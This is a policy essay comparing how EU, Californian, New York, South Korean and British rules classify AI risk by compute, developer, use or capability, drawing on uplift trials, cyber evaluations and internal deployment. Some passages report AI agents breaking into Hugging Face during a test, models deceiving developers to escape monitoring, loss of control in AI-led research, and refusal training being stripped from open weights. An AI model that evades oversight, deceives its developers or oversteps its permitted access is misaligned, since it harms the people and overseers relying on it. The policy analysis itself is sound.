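If a model's training compute is above the EU's threshold but below California's, its provider has to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 does not apply, whatever the model can do.

If better methods and data cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third each year, a developer could build an equally capable model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, just above the EU's line, and with 4 × 10^24 after two years, below both lines. At the same rate, the compute needed for an ability that first appeared at California's line would fall below the EU's in a little over two years. The true rate is uncertain and probably differs between abilities.

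The formula covers only the main training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that later stages, such as reinforcement learning, used 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute. At 20 per cent, the example's total rises to 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which doesn't change its legal position. But a model whose main run took 9 × 10^25 operations would total about 1.1 × 10^26, and SB 53 would cover it.

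Other parts of the total are harder to define. Carey writes that the EU's figure includes compute used to generate artificial training data, which California's definition does not mention. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a run that crashed and had to restart, or a failed experiment that added nothing to the model's ability. They also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Legislators could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and a company near a compute threshold would have reason to prefer the counting method that kept it below.

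### Where compute misjudges capability

The best-known evidence against compute thresholds came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that either small model used more than 10^26 FLOP in training.

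These models show that training compute can be a poor guide to which models are more capable. They don't show that a model capable of catastrophe went unregulated, since running a large cyberattack takes much more than being good at mathematics and coding. But coding skill matters for such attacks, so compute could also be a poor guide to which models have more dangerous abilities.

Reasoning models also do better when they have longer to work on a problem, but none of the laws' thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer. A developer could therefore make a finished model more capable without increasing its training compute, either by giving it more time or by running hundreds of copies on different parts of a task.

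Distillation creates another gap, because a small model trained on a large one's answers can acquire much of its ability for a fraction of the cost. SB 53 counts the compute behind an earlier model when a developer modifies it, so a version with some of its parameters removed probably stays covered. But a distilled model is usually a separate model, and the definition does not clearly include the compute used to train the larger one. New York's legislators addressed this problem in the first version of their law, so the gap in the amended law was their choice, not an unavoidable result of capability categories.

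Compute thresholds may also cover too many models. Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and argues that the threshold was meant to cover only a handful.

Two hundred models would clearly be too many if legislators want the threshold to cover only the leading ones. It may not be too many if they want to cover every model that can help to kill more than 50 people, because a model that can do so in 2027 will still be able to in 2030, even if other models have overtaken it. Better defences might reduce the danger by then.

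### Compute as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a proxy for danger only has to identify which developers must examine their models, because the examination can then find out what those models can do. SB 53 works roughly this way. It uses compute and revenue to identify large developers, which must then define capability thresholds in their frameworks and assess their models against them. Hacker and colleagues accept such thresholds as practical tools that spare small firms, provide clear rules and help regulators focus on the most likely sources of risk. They object only when a law treats the threshold as part of the definition of the risk.

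The reply works well against over-inclusion, because a developer whose model turns out to be harmless has lost some time and money on tests and paperwork. It works much less well against under-inclusion, because nobody has to examine the models that the filter doesn't flag. Doctors accept false alarms from cancer screening for a similar reason, since a second test can correct a false alarm but a patient whose cancer was missed goes untreated.

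A filter for catastrophic risk should therefore have a low threshold and some way to cover models below it. The EU's rule has both, and it lets developers rebut the presumption when it is wrong. SB 53 and South Korea's law set a higher threshold and provide no way to designate a model below it. How well the EU's designation power works depends on what the Commission knows, though, and few people may know what an obscure model can do.

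### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company instead of the model. In their sample text, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems. The law could then deal with all of a company's risky activities, whichever model they involved.

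They compare AI companies to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug generally stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. Some dangers in AI likewise do not come from any single model. A company might fail to guard a valuable training method from foreign spies, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A powerful agent with no knowledge of biological weapons might work with a weaker model that has that knowledge.

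The approach also avoids some arguments over definitions. A law that requires a report for every new model must define when a modified model counts as new, whereas a covered company could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it trains, stores or releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect company spending to change more slowly than training methods and to be easier for legislators to follow.

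A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending between subsidiaries. Banking regulators already deal with this by looking at who controls each firm, and SB 53 counts affiliates together. An attempt would also be easy to notice because so few companies are involved.

Spending is a better test than revenue for this purpose. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product yet could easily spend enough to meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, but it would not be a large developer under SB 53. It would not be one under the FRONTIER Act either, which requires both high spending and revenue above $50 million.

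Under existing American laws, company size matters only once a model exceeds the compute threshold. A company that spent $5 billion on small reasoning models, none of them above 10^26 FLOP, would have no duties under SB 53. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover that company, so it is a good way to address small models from rich companies.

### A small firm with a dangerous model

Small models from small companies are a harder test. Suppose a firm with 40 employees has $5 million in revenue and spends $30 million a year on AI. It trains a general-purpose model with 50 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, including many answers from a stronger model and a large collection of virology papers. Training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of thumb, about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold. The resulting model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen.

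The three state laws do not apply to the firm. SB 53 encourages developers to report safety incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require it, so the firm would not have to report even a near miss. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would not cover the firm either, because the firm spends about 3 per cent of the amount needed to qualify.

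In the EU, the firm would have the basic documentation and copyright duties of any general-purpose model provider. The Commission could place the model in the systemic-risk class, but it would first have to learn about the model and find that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It is unclear whether a model that equals them in virology but trails them in everything else would qualify.

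Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this case and admit that they have no very good answer. If only a few smaller firms could build such models, legislators might write separate rules for them. If many could build them, the options left include restricting who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure, partly using the most advanced models.

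Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The firm's model would fit such a definition, but someone would have to test the model to establish that, and a firm that expected new duties would have little reason to volunteer. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring tests from anyone who trains a general-purpose model on large amounts of hazardous biological data, whatever the model's size. They would then have to define that data, which may be as difficult as defining compute.

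California's annual review is unlikely to bring the firm under SB 53, because the Department of Technology must recommend definitions that keep the law focused on frontier models and well-resourced developers. The firm does not have a frontier model and is not well resourced.

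## Weapons and cyberattacks by users who hide their purpose

Suppose a man uses a general chatbot to help him make a pathogen. He hides his purpose from the company by splitting the work into dozens of questions that a biology student might ask. Under a law that classifies AI systems by intended purpose, the chatbot's class depends on what its provider says it is for, so the man's plan doesn't change its class.

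The argument that use-case tiers cannot capture this kind of danger has three premises:

- A general-purpose model has no single use for a law to classify.
- An attacker declares no purpose and ignores the duties of a deployer.
- The model's provider is often the last party able to prevent the harm.

If these premises hold, the law has to put duties on providers before anyone misuses their models, and a capability category is the obvious way to decide which providers have those duties. But each premise needs some qualification.

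### How well the argument holds

In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count all the uses of a tool like ChatGPT, which might be used for health care today and space exploration tomorrow. Harris said that regulating such a model use by use would be a losing game of whac-a-mole, at least for the more extreme risks.

However, a law can list only the few uses that worry legislators and presume that a general system has them unless its provider excludes them, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do. But if legislators added weapons development to such a list, providers would exclude it, since hardly any of them want that business. So the number of uses matters less than how easily a provider can rule one out on paper.

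Some AI tools have a narrow purpose that a law could list, such as software for redesigning viruses. But GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that general AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, which lets people use specialised tools they could not have operated themselves. A risk tier defined by the design software's purpose would not cover these agents.

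It is hard to dispute that duties on users fail against attackers. The EU Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and a terrorist who did count as a deployer would not arrange human oversight. But a law about uses can also put duties on providers. The EU's 2026 ban on AI-generated sexual images does this, since a provider can break it by lacking safeguards. A similar ban for weapons would depend on what a system can readily produce, so it would effectively be a capability rule.

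Where the model runs determines whether the provider is the last party able to prevent the harm. If it runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them and close the account. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that only developers can mitigate some harms, including those from models that make it easier to hack a bank or build a biological weapon. This is overstated, because a bank can repair its software and a company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders. Still, each of those defences covers only one route to harm, and the provider can guard against many.

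When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model. If an attacker runs such an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer's last chance to prevent the harm was before it published the weights.

### The case for regulating use

Opponents of model-level rules want the law to govern how people use AI. Perault (2025) argues for this in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. He points out that no single law governs how companies build computers and no special regime covers making hammers, but anyone who commits a crime with either is liable. The protocols underlying websites and email also carried no regulatory duties, which left developers free to build on them.

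Perault also thinks rules on development would do little for the public. A company's compliance paperwork doesn't change whether a fraudster who uses its model is liable, but it burdens startups that cannot afford dozens of lawyers. He would rather the government train prosecutors to handle crimes involving AI, help agencies share information, and pass new laws only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits exceed the costs.

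The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in 2024, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2024), that a model's creator can no more guarantee harmless use than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can. He expected that if creators were liable for harmful use, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools. A February 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, argues that nobody can recall a model that people have already copied, so governments should control chokepoints, such as DNA suppliers, that an attacker must pass through whichever model they use.

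This position is stronger than the case for use-case tiers, though the two are easy to confuse. A tier depends on a purpose stated in advance, but a criminal court judges what the defendant did, so hiding the purpose is no defence. A DNA supplier that checks its orders can also stop a customer who used a textbook rather than AI to learn what to order.

The hammer is a poor comparison for the worst cases, though, because one person with a hammer can hurt only a few people. Governments restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens before anyone misuses them. Ritchie prefers to compare AI with cars, where rules cover both how people drive and safety features such as seatbelts. Which comparison fits depends on how much damage one person could do with a model, which experiments can partly answer.

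The worry about startups is reasonable for rules that cover every developer, but California's SB 53 places most of its duties on large companies. Rules on use can also be more burdensome than rules on models. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes the view that insisting on regulating only "use" or "risk" often leads to far broader regulation. The EU's list of high-risk uses, which ranges from border control to marking exams, is a fair example.

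A model can help people get past chokepoints. SecureBio's testers found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help users evade screening. A government that relied on DNA suppliers to screen orders would therefore still depend partly on the safeguards in models.

### Punishment when the harm is irreversible

Punishment can be fairly effective against cyberattacks committed for money. Ransomware gangs want to stay free and spend what they take, so they care about the risk of prison. Their victims can often restore their systems, and courts can sometimes order the gangs to return the money. Criminal law also covers attempts and conspiracies, so the police can act before an attack if they learn of the plan.

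Criminal punishment can do much less about a pathogen that kills thousands. It can't bring the victims back, and the threat of it has little effect on an attacker who expects to die or never to be caught. Prison would stop a surviving attacker from trying again, but the first attack may already have been catastrophic.

The law could instead make AI companies pay for the harm, so that they take more care beforehand. This works badly when the damage exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. A company worth $5 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is at most $500,000, or 1/200 of the expected harm. Its owners would have reason to spend far too little on prevention even if courts always reached the right verdict. Compulsory insurance would reduce the gap, but only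 up to the amount insurers would cover.

### The British debate

Britain mostly regulates AI "at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors", as Baroness Lloyd of Effra, quoted by Ritchie, puts it. Existing laws and regulators cover fields such as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. Someone who privately asks a chatbot for help with a weapon doesn't clearly fall within any of these fields.

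The government also has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that AISI complements the regulators by helping them understand models better before deployment. Ritchie replies that AISI can find faults but cannot compel a company to cooperate or to fix them. Ritchie wants compulsory testing before release, enforced by a new regulator, and notes that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

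Ritchie takes seriously the objection that companies may tell AISI less if a regulator could use the information against them, and proposes keeping the two bodies separate, with strict limits on what they share. But a regulator that could not see AISI's findings would have to repeat many of the tests.

The UK government shifted its position several times in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a bill to ban superintelligence but were exploring narrower national security measures. A week later, a spokesperson conceded that the existing framework might not always be sufficient (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026). In October, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign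 AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps. They include a lack of legal powers to access models and to stop dangerous activity, and safeguards that are too weak where a release is irreversible.

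On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of the most advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his warning that rules adopted by Britain alone could restrict access to technology developed overseas. Constantin's *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (2026) described such a law as "not something any one country could pass". His position is compatible with the October clause, since a government can have the power to test models without requiring tests of every model.

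Reynolds objected to Britain acting alone, which leaves open whether regulation at the point of use can stop an attacker who hides his purpose. Ritchie thinks a regulator would strengthen Britain's bargaining position and need not block any model. Both positions face the same limit, because British testing could make a chatbot safer for British users but could not stop someone abroad from making a pathogen with a model Britain had refused.

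### Trials of biological uplift

All of this assumes that models help attackers. Capability categories for biological weapons depend on this help, called uplift, which researchers have tried to measure in trials. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), early studies found little uplift. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in quality between attack plans made with and without a model.

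Newer studies disagree, largely because they measured different things. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices work in a real laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems to solve on a computer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning exercise that Beam's developers used to assess the model's risk before release.

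| Study | Participants | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Models and internet, or internet alone | Eight weeks of laboratory work modelling the steps to make a virus | 5.2% completed the core steps with models, 6.6% without; no significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, 47 of them with science or engineering backgrounds | Models and internet, or internet alone | Eight sets of biology problems | 4.16 times more accurate with models |
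| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 people | Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight model | A plan for reconstructing a virus | No significant difference |

The laboratory trial took place between June and August 2025. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions. Those in the model group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent of those without), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

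With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is decent evidence against a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence of no uplift.

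One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which text cannot teach. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND tested this by reading the participants' notebooks and conversations (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original study counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded.

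Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41 per cent figure is probably higher than the others could have achieved with better advice, because the people who chose correctly may have been more able. Nobody has repeated the full trial with current models, so how much they would help is still unknown.

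The computer-based study may overstate the risk. It involved far fewer people, and answering a virology question correctly doesn't show that someone can make a working virus. But novices using models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so a provider that could in principle stop an attacker may not do so in practice.

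The Beam trial is the weakest of the three. One person using Kimi K3 earned about 85 per cent of that group's combined score, so a single participant could change the result. The developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Almost everyone else's low scores support that conclusion, but a comparison between two models cannot measure how much either one helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

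Even the newest models seem weak at some of the tasks a struggling novice would need help with. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met only about two in five of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't, so experts may gain more from these models.

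A threshold based only on novices would miss that, and the trials have so far produced little evidence about it. In a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, a co-author of the laboratory trial writes that trials with teams of experts will be substantially harder to run. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models during it. The post proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests can be trusted.

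Capability categories are based on the right quantity, but nobody can yet measure it well. In 2025, written tests suggested more danger than the laboratory trial found, and the trial was out of date by the time it was published. An article in Fortune (2026) objects more generally that no test can anticipate every task, tool and setting, and proposes continuous evaluation in real use. That would suit a model that often makes small mistakes, but it would be little help if the first failure anyone noticed was an epidemic.

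### What models can do in a cyberattack

Skill at cyberattacks is easier to measure. One AISI test simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, so success does not prove a model could break into a well-guarded company. But in April 2026, AISI observed some of its largest jumps in ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since judged that Astra meets its highest threshold.

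An open-weight model has also produced attacks on software that millions of people use. When developers fix a security flaw in Firefox, the fix becomes public before users receive the update, so an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test published on 29 October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to develop.

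Z.ai could not have closed the account of someone who did this with a downloaded copy. Firefox's developer was best placed to prevent the harm, by shortening the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it. This example supports the case for chokepoints, since a faster update protects users whichever model an attacker uses.

### The open-weight lag

On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the higher October figure does not show that the gap has widened.

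Safeguards on open-weight models are not improving as fast as the models' capabilities. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, so better refusals would not have helped for long.

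A category that covers only the newest models has a serious problem, because open-weight models catch up with them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one will match Astra's hacking ability in March or April 2027. By then other models will probably have overtaken Astra, so a category defined by comparison with the frontier would no longer cover that ability when anyone could download a model that has it. The EU's compute presumption could still cover the open-weight model, but only if its training used enough compute.

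A fixed threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help, would keep the open model in the class. The duties would have to apply before the developer published the weights, since AISI describes the risk of misuse after that as persistent and irreversible. METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials also makes sense only for models whose weights are unpublished, because the company must still be able to tighten its safeguards after seeing the results. A fixed threshold in European or American law might not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing its model worldwide.

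Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is more pessimistic. The debate was about Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model to selected organisations. Uren agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that governments can no longer confine abilities like those of Mythos to benign users. That is probably right over several years, but over six months, restricting access still gives defenders with the strongest models time to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. How much the delay helps depends on how quickly defenders use it, and many organisations are slow to install updates.

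A similar delay would help less against a pathogen, because protecting people from a pathogen takes longer than patching software. These estimates also don't show how long that delay would be, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

The lag also affects how developers judge their own releases. The Beam trial compared the new model with Kimi K3 to estimate its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already obtain. This comparison makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But if every developer compares its new model only with the last open one, nobody will notice the gradual increases in risk that OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline is meant to reveal. A law on open-weight models would need a similar fixed baseline.

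## Models used inside the company that built them

A company can keep a dangerous model away from most attackers by not releasing it. But the model can still do harm while only the company's staff use it, and a rule that takes effect when the company sells a product comes too late to prevent that harm.

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo also cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

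Staff may also work with a riskier version than customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can edit a company's code, start training runs and call on other AI systems.

Someone could steal a model's weights from the company's servers as soon as training ends, even if the company never releases the model. The thief can then do as much with the weights as if the company had published them.

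Harmful behaviour can also appear while a company is still training or testing a model. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. The harm came from the developer's own test, so a rule about customers' uses would not have applied.

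A model that does AI research could pass its flaws on to its successors. If it writes the training code, picks the data and builds the tests for the next model, a subtle fault in its work could make that model behave worse and make the problem harder to notice. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, could become "more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

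### AI research and cryptography

Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate, published in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, relies on ratings by the company's own models. Anthropic measured human oversight separately, so the 26 per cent is not the share of work done without supervision.

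METR, an outside group, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind the published conclusions.

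The other case concerns the cryptography that keeps internet traffic private. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to find attacks on HAWK, a newer scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had already told the US government.

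The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but an employee or a thief could have misused the findings before any customer had the models. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also moving their own systems to newer cryptography sooner than planned, and now expect to finish in the first half of 2027. The weaknesses had always existed, so a hostile government might have found them anyway, and early testing gave defenders more time.

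AI research and cryptography are not among the high-risk uses listed in the EU Act's eight Annex III areas or South Korea's ten fields. Under the South Korean law, the dispute over the word "provides" would also arise for any model that never left its developer.

### The EU's research exemptions

Article 2(8) of the EU Act excludes research, testing and development of a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. This exclusion probably covers the cryptography work if the companies were only testing the models.

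The EU AI Act's research exemption, Article 2(8), is harder to apply when one AI model is used to develop another. When Claude writes training code for its successor, the successor is still in development, but Claude is already in use. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) exempts only work done before internal deployment.

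The other exemption, Article 2(6), covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, as do Kwon and Casper. Recital 25, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act's articles, supports their reading. It distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research and keeps other systems that people use for research within the Act.

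The Act does not define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while improving a factory's production process counts as product-oriented research. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study deception would be scientific. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently in training would be product-oriented, as would much of the work an AI company wants from an AI researcher.

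The analogy may not hold. A tonne has no obvious equivalent in computing, and Pistillo concedes that some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. The EU's data protection law also weakens the analogy, since one of its recitals counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. If courts followed that law, much of Anthropic's research could qualify.

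A model that the company also sells would still fall outside the exemption because of the words "sole purpose". A company might avoid this by building a research system around a general-purpose model, using the system only for research, and claiming the exemption for the system alone. Pistillo leaves open whether this would work, and another chapter of the same commentary gives a different view.

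### A general-purpose model that never reaches the market

Even if neither exemption applies, the duties for general-purpose models may not apply to a model used only inside the company that built it. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when companies place them on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On a plain reading, the company has none of these duties for a model it keeps internal.

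Pistillo's main answer relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if the company that built it integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal research agent is such a system, because a model alone cannot edit code or start a training run. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover weak, specialised systems that a company used internally but not the most capable general ones.

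Under the same recital, however, the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines likewise says that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the process is essential to a product or service for third parties, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

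For AI research, much depends on the meaning of "essential". Anthropic sells models, and Claude helps to build them. The company could argue that Claude is not essential because its engineers could build the next model without it, only more slowly. That argument would have been convincing in February, when Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work. It is weaker at 26 per cent and would be hard to defend at 80 per cent.

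The duties are less likely to cover the cryptography tests. If a company tests a model, decides it is too dangerous to sell, and shelves it, the model supports no product, so the duties might never begin. Someone could still steal the model from the company's servers.

A company that plans to release a model has some duties before the release. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the compute threshold, and the risks it assesses must include those that come from developing the model. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also test whether a model can automate AI research, and describe how they use it to develop other models. But Kwon and Casper point out that a company's detailed report is due only when it puts the model on the market. The Commission could therefore know for months that a model exists without knowing much about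 what it can do.

Geography also limits the Act, which might not apply at all to an American company that used a model only in California. Pistillo thinks the Act could apply if staff in Europe used the model or its research results, but it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models, whether or not it releases them. Section 22757.12 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

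AI research by Claude fits these duties well. The law also treats a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the model does it to escape controls or monitoring, it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt.

Kwon and Casper find weaknesses in how the law works. A developer must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define that word. The state receives summaries rather than the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. Whistleblower protection helps, but only if an employee notices a problem and is willing to report it.

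The cryptography findings fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk less well, because it leaves out cyberattacks under meaningful human oversight. Researchers were testing the models, and a person would probably direct any attack that used the findings. A company might reasonably leave such a discovery out of its quarterly summary. The law has a similar gap for theft, because stealing a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. California's legislators could close both gaps by changing the definitions.

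### AI research as a listed use

A law that sorts AI by use could list AI research as high-risk. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, give it as an example of a high-stakes setting, along with critical infrastructure and the military.

Listing AI research as a high-risk use would work better than listing weapons development, because an AI company knows when it is using a model for AI research. The company is also both provider and deployer, so it controls the model and how its staff use it. A law could require the company to restrict the model's permissions, keep logs, and have people approve changes to training code.

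In the EU, the Parliament and the Council would have to add AI research as a ninth area in Annex III and clarify the research exemptions. They would also need to keep the new area from becoming too broad, since a student who uses a coding assistant to train a small model is doing AI research. A compute threshold would exclude the student, but the classification would then no longer depend on use alone. Legislators could instead cover only work in which a model changes another model's training without a person's approval.

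Listing a use as high-risk would help less with cryptography. Cryptographers decide which systems to trust by trying to break them, and the two companies were trying to find out what their models could do. If a law classified these tests as high-risk, companies would have a reason to run fewer of them. Listing a use would help even less with theft, because a thief can take a model before anyone has used it, so duties to protect the weights have to apply to the model or the company.

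Rules based on capability can also take effect too late. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would have officials evaluate models for scheming and loss of control, which are mainly worries about powerful systems with few restrictions. But Kwon and Casper conclude that its enforcement provisions would apply only once a company released a system. Legislators can get the timing wrong whether they classify risk by use or by capability, because when a rule takes effect is a separate choice.

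### The incentive not to test

When finding a dangerous ability triggers duties, a company can have a strong incentive not to test for it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new model has such an ability. Testing would cost $2 million, and finding the ability would bring duties and delays costing $200 million. If the ability existed but went undetected, the company would pay an average of $5 million in damages. The expected cost is therefore $62 million with testing and $1.5 million without it.

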